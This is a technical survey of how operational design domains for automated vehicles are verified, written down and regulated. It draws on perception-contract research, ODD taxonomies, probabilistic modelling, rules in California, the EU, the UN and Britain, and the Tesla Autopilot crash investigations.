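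Overall conformance can also be high when part of the domain is dangerous. If a tenth of the samples came from one range of sun angles, every estimate in that range could fall outside the contract and overall conformance could still be 90%. The figure also depends on how often each condition appears among the samples. If engineers sampled sun angles evenly for an airport where the sun is low on most winter afternoons, the figure would give low sun too little weight for those afternoons. Li and colleagues accept that their guarantees make sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in deployment.

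Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, note that earlier work on perception contracts had not examined changes in visual conditions. They propose a guarantee that weakens gradually as those conditions change. They first model the system with ranges of probabilities instead of single values, and compute an upper limit β on the chance that a run is unsafe. Then they collect runs in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the system there still fits the model. With confidence 1 − γ, a run in the new environment is then safe with probability at least 1 − β. If that environment looks very different, γ rises and the developer can see that the guarantee now holds with little confidence. So far they have tested this on two small simulated tasks.

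The landing model's equations describe the position, heading, pitch and speed of one aircraft, but not wind, other aircraft or objects on the runway. More sampling cannot make up for these omissions. DaRePC could therefore classify a light level as safe even if the aircraft would hit a maintenance truck on the runway.

People also choose which environmental variables the algorithm searches. Miao and colleagues say that it can be hard to identify every factor that influences perception, so they rely on experts to name the main ones. DaRePC also relies on experts, and it can find an unexpected boundary between safe and unsafe light only because someone chose to vary the light.

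### Working back from the safety requirement

DaRePC measures the network's errors and then checks whether the vehicle can tolerate them. An earlier method by Hsieh and colleagues reverses this order. It divides the vehicle's possible states into cells and computes, for each cell, how far estimates may stray before the vehicle could become unsafe. These limits serve as contracts that are correct by construction. The method then measures how often the real network conforms to them, which varies.

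The test used a simulated electric vehicle that keeps to its lane by camera, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. When the cells were smallest, more than 90% of estimates stayed within the limit in several of them. When the test covered only two-lane roads, the share rose in those same cells because the network's estimates varied less. This is direct evidence that a narrower domain can make a perception assumption easier to meet.

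The share was very low when the vehicle was in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead. The proof required that the vehicle's deviation never grow, and a deviation of almost zero leaves no room for error. Hsieh and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since the vehicle is where it should be. They also warn against reading the share as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because nobody knows how the test conditions relate to those on real roads.

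In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave the network out of the analysis. They model the controller and the vehicle, let the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong, and trace each failure back to the estimates that led to it. This gives them the weakest assumption, which allows every sequence of estimates that keeps the vehicle safe and rules out all others. The method requires no images or other data.

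One example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway using TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of its direction. In the coarsest model, position and heading have three values each, so TaxiNet can return nine different estimates. Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the line and points at least 12° to the right of the line's direction. Three of the nine estimates are acceptable because they make the controller turn left. The other six take the aircraft off the taxiway or past the heading limit. TaxiNet's estimate of the position or heading may therefore be wrong, as long as the controller still steers in the correct direction.

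The assumptions are small enough to inspect. In the coarsest model, the controller and aircraft together have 99 states and the assumption has seven. With 101 values for position, the controller and aircraft have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

A real network will eventually violate such an assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues used TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images to calculate the probability that it violates the assumption during a run. The probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. For this calculation, they used a stricter form of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, so the aircraft can check it while moving. A violation makes the system abort, which does not necessarily cause an accident.

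The weakest assumption specifies what perception has to achieve, but not the conditions in which a given network achieves it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) provide some of that information in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly for 91.25% of images in a bright set and 53.87% in a dark set. An average would describe neither condition, so they build a separate probabilistic model for each. They then link the models to calculate an upper bound on the probability of leaving the taxiway during a run that passes through both conditions in any order.

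Watson and colleagues point out that a contract provides no such probability once perception has violated it. A developer who has a probability for darkness can choose whether to exclude darkness from the ODD or accept a few seconds of it.

Engineers can also calculate how changes in the scene affect the image instead of sampling the effects. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) derives limits on how much each pixel can change when objects in the scene shift position or undergo other geometric changes. It then propagates these limits through the controller to bound the states that the vehicle can reach. The limits cover every geometric change in the chosen range, which sampling cannot do, but they do not cover glare or fog.

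### The written domain and the network's actual domain

The glare patch is an example of a wider problem. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference, Ryan and McDermid argue that the ODD people write differs fundamentally from the one a machine-learning component actually has. People list conditions they find difficult, such as fog and rain, but a network processes arrays of numbers and may fail where a person sees no difficulty. Ryan and McDermid show a picture of street art on a building that an object detector labelled as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

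Ryan and McDermid expect that a more detailed ODD and more training data would close only a few of these gaps, and might give developers false confidence. They propose that engineers examine the trained network to find its actual domain, then look for ways to handle each gap elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the network only if a gap is dangerous and nothing else works better. They are unsure whether this is feasible, partly because someone has to translate the network's internal representation into conditions a safety engineer can use.

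The cruise-control results support the view that human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide. The correction worked in eight of nine scenarios in the second-worst weather, but in only five of nine in the third-worst, which had less fog and rain. Even so, neither this study nor DaRePC finds a network's whole domain, since a search over light and fog will not reveal, for example, that the network mistakes murals for buses.

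Christensen and colleagues build an ODD from recorded operating conditions instead. In their view, experts can often state the range of each variable but find it almost impossible to define beforehand how the variables interact. In their method, each recorded condition that belongs to the ODD becomes an anchor. An anchor has an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the anchor itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinities of all N anchors combine into one score:

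α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If a new condition has affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two anchors and 0 to the rest, its score is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. The condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a set threshold. When a recorded condition from outside the ODD scores too high, the method narrows the anchors that contribute most until the score is low enough.

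An ODD of this kind can have holes. The smallest convex shape around all the safe landing conditions would probably cover the glare patch, while anchors could leave it out. However, the method does not prove that the vehicle is safe inside the boundary. It relies on someone having correctly sorted the recorded conditions into those that belong in the ODD and those that do not.

A computed domain is valid only for the version of the system it was computed from, so a developer has to recompute the ODD after changing either the network or the controller. Ryan and McDermid point out that retraining may change a network's actual domain substantially, in which case engineers have to revise the safety measures they built around the old one. Miao and colleagues tested three cruise controllers with the same cameras, networks and correction. One was safe in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios, and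 another in only six.

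## How do developers write the boundary down?

Test engineers use a written ODD to choose tests, regulators use it to judge the vehicle, and programmers turn it into checks that run while the vehicle drives. They must all interpret it the same way, whether experts declared the domain or an algorithm computed it. Standards bodies have therefore published taxonomies, ordered lists of the attributes an ODD may need to limit.

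### The standard taxonomies

Khastgir (2020) sorted these attributes into three branches in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published as PAS 1883.

- **Scenery** covers what stays in place, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces, signs, bridges and buildings, along with temporary structures such as roadworks.
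- **Environmental conditions** cover weather, particles in the air, light, and radio and satellite connections.
- **Dynamic elements** cover traffic, including animals and parked cars, and the automated vehicle itself, whose speed is an attribute.

ISO drew on PAS 1883 for its international standard, ISO 34503, and kept the three branches. It made air temperature a separate weather attribute and added rules for the format of the definition. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard. Not all frameworks use the same attributes. DGITM (2022), a French government directorate for transport, found that all the approaches it compared describe the fixed features of the road but differ on whether visibility and traffic density help to define an ODD.

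Developers can choose how much detail to give, but a broad term commits them to everything under it. In PAS 1883, "roundabouts" covers five types, each with or without traffic lights, making ten kinds in all. Likewise, a developer who allows "rain" without setting a limit also allows cloudbursts.

### A short ODD for the shuttle

A first draft for the driverless shuttle might read: "The shuttle runs between the station and the hospital in daylight and good visibility, in dry weather or light rain, at low speed and in normal town traffic." Most of these terms need a number or a list.

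| Draft wording | What is unclear | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Between the station and the hospital | Whether the shuttle may follow a diversion | The 3 km path on a dated map, with no diversions |
| Daylight | When dusk begins, and whether low sun counts | Ambient light above 2,000 lux, with the sun at least 10° above the horizon |
| Good visibility | Whether it refers to a person's sight or a sensor's | Meteorological optical range of at least 200 m |
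| Light rain | The period and area over which to measure it | Less than 2.5 mm per hour, averaged over one minute at a gauge on the route |
| (Road surface missing) | Whether ice or puddles matter | Dry or wet asphalt, with no ice, snow or standing water |
| Low speed | The limit | At most 25 km/h |
| Normal town traffic | Who may be present, and how many | Cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians, with at most 20 people within 30 m |

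The figures for light and rain follow Khastgir, and the others are illustrative. Meteorological optical range is the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. Khastgir warns that visibility relates to human sight, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light.

The averaging period can change how rain is classified. If 2.4 mm of rain falls in ten minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is 2.4 mm per hour, which counts as light rain. But during those ten minutes, the rain falls at 14.4 mm per hour, which is heavy on Khastgir's scale. The road surface needs its own entry because the road stays wet after the rain stops.

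Some limits also depend on each other. Khastgir gives the example of a system that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. Developers can write such a rule as a sentence, but it doesn't fit in a checklist with one row per attribute. If the shuttle's developer adds "at most 20 km/h on a wet road", the wet stopping distance falls from 9.5 m to 6.6 m. The safety contract then needs to assume only that nobody steps out less than 8 m ahead, and the shuttle can still run in light rain.

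Published definitions can be vague too. PAS 1883 includes the ODD of the Capri project's off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. Its checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", but gives no maximum depth. A second version, written as sentences, allows both with no depth restriction. It also allows rain of up to 10 mm per hour, which includes some rain that Khastgir classes as "heavy", but omits the averaging period that PAS 1883 requires.

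### Permitted conditions and forbidden conditions

The shuttle's table does not mention hail. In *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre, distinguishes two kinds of definition. A restrictive definition lists what is permitted, so it excludes hail if hail is not listed, while a permissive definition lists what is forbidden, so it would allow hail in the same case.

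| Condition | Restrictive definition (permitted list) | Permissive definition (forbidden list) |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
| In the taxonomy but not on the list | Outside | Inside |
| Not in the taxonomy | Outside | Undefined |

Hail belongs in the middle row, because PAS 1883 mentions it as a possible attribute. Confetti in the air belongs in the bottom row, because PAS 1883 has an entry for volcanic ash but not for confetti.

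The names are easy to confuse. Even Connected Places Catapult swaps them in one paragraph, where it gives "Motorways only" as an example of permissive language.

The choice also changes what a developer has to prove. Under a permissive definition, the safety guarantee has to hold in hail. A restrictive definition removes that requirement, but the shuttle's software then has to detect hail and stop.

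Connected Places Catapult considers the restrictive reading closer to SAE International's definition of an ODD, because nobody can have "specifically designed" a system for a condition they did not foresee. A purely restrictive list can become very long, so the Catapult recommends combined expressions such as "all roads except…". It also suggests an "other" entry at each level of the taxonomy, so that a developer can explicitly exclude, for example, every unusual type of junction.

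Changes to the taxonomy cause errors in both kinds of list. Suppose a new edition adds electric scooters. An old permissive definition now allows them, although nobody designed the vehicle for them. An old restrictive definition excludes them, so an engineer who uses it to select tests will leave out every scenario with a scooter, even if scooters use the route. Connected Places Catapult therefore recommends tying each ODD to a single version of the taxonomy.

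### Definitions that software can read

OpenODD is a standard for writing an ODD so that software can process it. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 in April 2025. Developers supply their own taxonomy, such as the one in ISO 34503, and write rules that include or exclude conditions. They can store the ODD in a spreadsheet, in YAML (a plain-text data format) or in the language that ASAM uses for test scenarios, and convert it between these formats. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that a Volkswagen engineer has described how the company's automated-driving affiliate, MOIA America, is implementing OpenODD.

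The concept paper that preceded the standard compares an ODD to a database query that selects, from all possible situations, those that meet its conditions. Every situation must be either inside or outside the ODD. ASAM acknowledges that no taxonomy can be exhaustive, so a definition can be complete only relative to the taxonomy it uses. In the concept paper's design, a developer must state only the taxonomy and whether the definition is permissive or restrictive. A permissive ODD with no further conditions allows everything in the taxonomy, including lanes 1.5 m wide, which are too narrow for an ordinary car.

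A machine-readable definition also has to state what its terms mean. One example in the concept paper defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm per hour with drops larger than 1 mm. Rain of 6 mm per hour with large drops is heavy by that definition but moderate on Khastgir's scale. Two developers who both exclude "heavy rain" may therefore have different domains, and software can detect the difference by comparing the numbers.

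Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, wrote an ISO 34503 domain in Pkl, Apple's configuration language. Their template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 m. It also requires the developer to choose between left-hand and right-hand traffic, because that attribute has no default. Lane width defaults to 2.7 m, which saves work but lets a limit enter the ODD without anyone having considered it. Skoglund and colleagues advise developers to set safety-critical values explicitly.

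Software can still misapply a correct rule. Connected Places Catapult gives the example of a vehicle that must not turn right at roundabouts. If the test database labels each scenario only with the manoeuvres and junctions it contains, a search will reject a scenario in which the vehicle turns right at a T-junction and later left at a roundabout. That scenario is within the ODD, so the vehicle should have been tested on it.

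### The domain of Mercedes-Benz DRIVE PILOT

DRIVE PILOT is a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, so it may ask the driver to take over. Shakeri (2024), in *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles*, summarised its limits as of April 2024:

| | Needed to switch the system on | Led to a request to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Autobahn (German motorway) with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels | Construction site |
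| Speed | Up to 60 km/h | – |
| Traffic | Heavy traffic | Adverse traffic conditions |
| Weather | – | Heavy rain, snowstorms, heavy fog |

These limits remove much of what makes the shuttle's street hard to model. Pedestrians and cyclists are banned from motorways, which also have no crossroads. In a slow queue, the surrounding vehicles tend to move at similar speeds. DRIVE PILOT could therefore drive more than twice as fast as the shuttle and still need a simpler model of other people's behaviour.

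The summary lists the conditions permitted for switching the system on and the conditions that make it hand control back. Moderate rain is on neither list, so a reader cannot tell whether it was inside the domain. The summary gives figures only for speed and the number of lanes. The software must have used some threshold for heavy rain, but a driver could not tell from this description when to expect a request to take over.

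Connected Places Catapult proposes that the ODD of a Level 4 vehicle should contain only conditions that someone can predict before the vehicle enters them. A map shows where the tunnels are, but a downpour or a new construction site can be unexpected. Unlike DRIVE PILOT, the shuttle has no driver who could take over when that happens.

### Keeping descriptions and training data consistent

*Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) compares what industry needs from an ODD with what researchers have produced. It collects the needs from standards and industry reports and matches published methods to them. It also arranges the literature along the V-model, a standard scheme that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing.

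Hillen and colleagues concluded that the uses of an ODD differ too much for one description to serve them all. This is compatible with SAE International's rule that a feature has only one ODD, because engineers can describe the same domain in several ways. But the descriptions may then diverge, as the two versions of the Capri domain did. Hillen and colleagues also found a lack of methods for managing changes to an ODD, and they see potential in using existing knowledge more systematically to define one.

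Training data should also match the ODD. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a doctoral project published in 2026, Rabe proposes a way to link the two. Engineers first describe the domain in ordinary language and break it down into dimensions such as road type and weather. They then turn it into a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's possible motion, the other road users and the surroundings, and use logical rules to remove impossible combinations. Finally, they match each data point, such as a recorded image, to the scenarios it illustrates, and add or remove data where necessary.

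Engineers can follow the links in both directions. They can look up how many images show the scenario "cyclist ahead, wet road, low sun", or start with an image taken at night and see that it lies outside the shuttle's ODD. Rabe proposes checking whether every scenario has data, whether it has enough, and whether the data represent the domain without bias.

Rabe expects the method to make datasets much smaller without harming performance, but has not yet tested it on standard driving datasets. Removing all data from outside the ODD could also be a mistake, because the shuttle has to pull over when heavy rain ends its service, and its perception network needs images of heavy rain to do so.

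### Adding probabilities to the domain

The shuttle's ODD allows both dry weather and light rain but does not specify how often each occurs, so the same ODD can produce different overall miss rates. Suppose the shuttle fails to detect 0.1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 1% in light rain. In a town where 10% of its encounters with pedestrians happen in rain, it misses 0.19% of pedestrians overall. In a town where 40% happen in rain, it misses 0.46%. A test with equal numbers of dry and rainy cases would give 0.55%.

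In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (September 2026), Wiesbrock proposes that engineers divide the ODD into classes of situation and specify a probability for each. They can then draw test cases in realistic proportions, or reweight the results of tests they have already run. Wiesbrock shows why the proportions matter with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses mainly cat pictures measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses mainly dog pictures measures 86%. With the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, accuracy is 90.7%.

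A distribution also records which conditions tend to occur together. Suppose the sun is low for 10% of the shuttle's service and the road is wet for 20%. If the two were independent, they would coincide 2% of the time. If both are common in winter and half of the low-sun periods have a wet road, they coincide 5% of the time. A list of ranges permits the combination in either case but doesn't show how often it occurs.

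Wiesbrock asks engineers only for how often each attribute takes each value and for simple functions that describe how attributes depend on each other. With 20 attributes, no one could enter a probability by hand for every combination. An algorithm uses the engineers' inputs to build a Bayesian network, a model in which the probabilities of one variable depend on the values of others. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation.

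The distribution also makes it possible to calculate how many random tests are enough. If the highest acceptable failure rate is p₀ and engineers expect a true rate p below it, they need about

n = (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

tests, where z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of wrongly failing a good system and wrongly passing a bad one. With both risks at 5%, z₁ and z₂ are 1.645. For p₀ = 1% and p = 0.5%, n is about 3,100. For rates a hundred times lower, it is about 315,000. Wiesbrock recommends simulation because so many labelled test cases would take too long to collect.

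When safety tests follow realistic proportions, rare situations get few tests, however dangerous they are. A class that makes up one in a thousand situations would appear about three times in 3,100 tests. An average can also hide a serious weakness in one group. Wiesbrock describes a detector that misses one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally large, the detector roughly meets an overall target of one in 100 million, even though it misses dark-skinned people at twice the target rate. Wiesbrock therefore requires the detector to meet the target for each group separately, in tests that use the distribution within that group.

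Wiesbrock would ideally keep dividing the classes until the system is equally likely to fail anywhere within a class, but accepts that this is hardly possible in practice. The probabilities also cover only situations inside the ODD. To estimate how often the shuttle will encounter a downpour or another excluded condition, engineers would have to extend the model to everything that can happen on the route.

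## What do regulators require of the declared domain?

Most regulators let the manufacturer define the ODD, and they then decide whether the vehicle is safe enough inside it. European regulators use type approval, in which an authority tests and approves a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this with the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and no federal regulation covers automated driving. Some states require permits instead.

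| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Limits the regulator puts on the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| California's deployment rules | In force, revised in April 2026 | Heavy trucks must keep to specified routes |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | In force since 2021 | Only roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic; at most 130 km/h |
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving systems | Draft, in its objection period | No particular type of road |
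| EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | A predefined area, a predefined route, or parking |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Locations and circumstances named in each authorisation |

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted it. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is open to countries without type approval. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) dates the text's adoption to 24 June, but each country still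 has to decide whether to write it into domestic law.

### Who draws the boundary

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits. Its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to identify the ODD and certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also list the conditions in which they cannot drive reliably, such as bad weather, and tell local authorities which roads the vehicles will use and at what hours.

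The DMV itself sets part of the domain for heavy trucks. Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026) reported that the April revision lifted a ban on autonomous vehicles over 10,001 pounds. These trucks must stay on specified routes and off local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless such a road is on a direct route to a depot or similar site. Since July 2026, emergency officials have also been able to temporarily close part of a driverless car's domain. The manufacturer has two minutes after receiving their message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

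In the EU, the manufacturer sets the ODD's conditions and boundaries, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers only three uses. The driverless shuttle would qualify as "hub-to-hub" because it follows a predefined route between fixed end points. UN Regulation 157 is narrower still. Its first version, under which Mercedes-Benz obtained approval for DRIVE PILOT, capped the speed at 60 km/h.

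Britain's Act does not use the term ODD. A vehicle passes its "self-driving test" if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and circumstances its maker intends it for. The Secretary of State then names those places and circumstances in the authorisation, making the developer's proposed boundary a legal condition. The Act leaves most of the detailed requirements to later regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026, ahead of the full scheme.

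### What evidence has to cover the domain

California is unusual in setting a minimum test distance. Before applying, most manufacturers must test for 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". The minimum is 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles, which presumably include the shuttle, and a million miles for heavy trucks, half of those miles without a driver.

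For the shuttle, 10,000 miles is about 5,400 trips. If someone steps out less than 9.5 m ahead on one trip in 10,000, as assumed earlier, there is a 58% chance that this never happens during the whole test programme. The shuttle could therefore meet the mileage requirement without encountering the case that its safety proof leaves out.

The manufacturer must also describe a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. In California, the safety case must cover faults, the limits of the intended design, the AI components, cybersecurity and daily operation. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death.

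The European Commission uses the same phrase but considers a risk unreasonable if the overall level is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria. A footnote to the regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence through driving alone, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a single shuttle running day and night some 3,400 years. The Commission therefore also accepts simulation and assesses the manufacturer's safety management, alongside tests on tracks and roads.

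*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) sorts the requirements in UN Regulation 157 by how an authority can check them. Some allow a clear pass or fail in each test. General requirements need an argument supported by numbers. Soft requirements, such as aiming to hold a steady course in the lane to avoid confusing other drivers, have no metric in the regulation.

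Regulation 185 will depend much more on argument. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the UN negotiations, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley likewise found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft of the parallel technical regulation, though manufacturers must describe the ODD's geography, roads, weather, lighting and traffic.

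The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, treats this driver as a general concept. Each manufacturer explains how it applies the concept, and no method counts as better than the others. Under a related proposal, the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the manufacturer justifies how many scenarios it used to test the vehicle's response when it can no longer continue. The proposal removes references to statistical methods for choosing that number. Two companies could therefore support the same ODD with very different amounts of evidence, and the authority would have to judge whether each amount was enough.

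### What must happen at the boundary

The EU rules are the most explicit about leaving the ODD. The system must recognise its ODD's conditions and boundaries, detect when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate exits. When it reaches a boundary, it must perform a manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

The Commission lists seven conditions that the system must recognise: rain or snow, time of day, light, fog or mist, road markings, road category and, where it applies, geographical area. None of them concerns the number or behaviour of other road users. The list is a minimum, so the shuttle's developer could add its limit of 20 people within 30 m. The developer would then have to show that the shuttle can count those people.

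Under UN Regulation 157, the manufacturer declares the situations in which the system will hand control back to the driver. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds of being asked to take over, the system normally begins a manoeuvre to stop the car. Britain's Act similarly requires a vehicle that hands over to a person to give enough warning and to deal safely with a failure to respond. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes guidance for Regulation 185 under which every automated feature must aim to stop in a safe and lawful place after ODD exit, whether or not a person is there to take over.

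California allows a wider range of reactions when a vehicle is outside its ODD. The manufacturer describes the reaction, which may be a handover, a stop ordered by remote staff or an automatic stop. This is slightly at odds with the certificate that the vehicle is incapable of driving itself outside its ODD, because a sudden downpour can put the shuttle there while it is moving. In practice, the certificate can only mean that the shuttle will not start a trip outside its ODD or continue one there.

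Regulators can also punish a manufacturer or shrink its domain. The California DMV may cut the permitted area, road types, weather, hours or fleet size, and may do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. California restricted freeway driving in November 2026. The DMV may also immediately suspend a permit if the manufacturer deploys functions that it did not disclose. In the EU, authorities can withdraw an approval or order a recall, and the Commission can impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle. British ministers will be able to fine the company responsible for a self-driving vehicle, or to vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

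### How a larger domain gets approval

California has the most detailed procedure for changing a declared domain. A manufacturer must submit an amended application before it adds a type of road, a new area or different hours, lifts a restriction on a condition such as rain, or changes the vehicle model or level of automation. The manufacturer must also update the safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles throughout the intended ODD, or 10,000 for a low-speed vehicle. It may not deploy the change until the DMV approves it.

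The rules are less strict about speed, because the list includes only increases of more than 15 mph. The shuttle's developer could raise the limit from 25 to 49 km/h without triggering that clause. With the same reaction time and braking as before, the shuttle's stopping distance on a wet road would grow from 9.5 m to about 30 m. The safety contract would then need a much stronger assumption about pedestrians, even though the streets, hours and weather in the ODD would be the same.

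In the EU, the ODD is part of the information a manufacturer files for type approval. If the ODD changes, the manufacturer has to notify the authority, which decides whether to extend the approval and whether more tests are necessary. UN Regulation 157 works in much the same way. In Britain, the Secretary of State would have to vary the authorisation.

The EU has also begun to relax its limit on driverless vehicles approved under its small-series scheme, which is 1,500 registrations per type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking, and adds safety requirements specific to car parks. The operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD, such as a new layout. This matters because the surroundings can change while the vehicle and its paperwork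 stay the same.

### Driver assistance in the United States

Most of these controls do not apply to cars that need constant human supervision. California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) excludes such cars from the state's testing rules. The new UN framework does not cover them either, but UN Regulation No. 171 does. Its text on EUR-Lex ties the assistance to "system operational boundaries" and leaves the driver responsible throughout.

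In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla intended Autopilot's steering for limited-access highways, which have no crossing traffic, but the software also worked on this road. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents, recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers install safeguards to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to develop a way to verify those safeguards. The NTSB's recommendations are not binding.

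In March 2019 another Tesla driver using Autopilot died when the car hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB found that Tesla's failure to limit where the system could be used contributed to the crash. Tesla told investigators that ODD limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable. That is hard to reconcile with *J3016*, in which a Level 2 feature has an ODD. Tesla's position makes some sense if the driver is watching the road, but the NTSB found that the drivers in both Florida crashes were not.

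A limit on road type would not have prevented every crash. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a barrier on a freeway in Mountain View, California, and Tesla intended Autopilot to be used on freeways. The NTSB's companion recommendation, for better monitoring of the driver's attention, was more relevant to that crash.

In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla was the only one of six manufacturers that had not responded to the 2017 recommendations. Geographical limits were feasible, since General Motors' Super Cruise worked only on roads that the company had mapped. In December 2023, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and checks to their software, but the update did not confine Autopilot's steering to limited-access highways. NHTSA reported in April 2024 that foreseeable misuse had apparently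 played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes, and opened an inquiry into whether the recall had gone far enough. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, in which a car on Autopilot ran through a junction where the road ended.

Tesla stopped offering Autopilot in the United States and Canada in January 2026. Its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is meant for city streets as well as highways. NHTSA began investigating that system in October 2025 over reports of cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. When people use a system outside the domain it was designed for, the manufacturer can fix the mismatch by enforcing the old boundary or declaring a wider one, but only enforcement makes the environment simpler.

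### Testing, argument and proof

None of these regimes requires a mathematical proof that a vehicle is safe throughout its ODD. UN Regulation 157 has a requirement that would suit one. If a slower car cuts in, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision in seconds is greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. Multiplying by v gives a distance, 0.35v + v²/12. This is the shuttle's stopping-distance formula with a reaction time of 0.35 s and braking of 6 m/s². For a difference of 30 km/h, the system must cope with any gap of more than 8.7 m.

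This is effectively a safety contract, and a theorem prover could check a model of the system against it. The authority instead tests the real car at selected speeds. These tests include the actual sensors and brakes, which a model might misrepresent, but safety at speeds between those tested has to be argued.

The EU's parking rules are stricter and require the vehicle to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. The European Commission can require this partly because the domain is narrow, limited to parking areas and a top speed of 30 km/h. Even so, as on the shuttle's street, the vehicle cannot avoid someone who steps out too close to it. Compliance is assessed through a list of test scenarios, for which the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. Many of them use the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable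 road user that the system can detect. The manufacturer specifies that object, so the tests could leave out a toddler smaller than it, though the vehicle would still be required to avoid hitting the toddler.

For wider domains, the EU standard compares overall risk, and an average can hide a dangerous condition, as it can in test results. The shuttle could meet this standard even if it were far more dangerous than a human driver in low sun. An authority could still object, because the EU rules separately require the system to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in the ODD, and list low sun as a possible cause of such scenarios.

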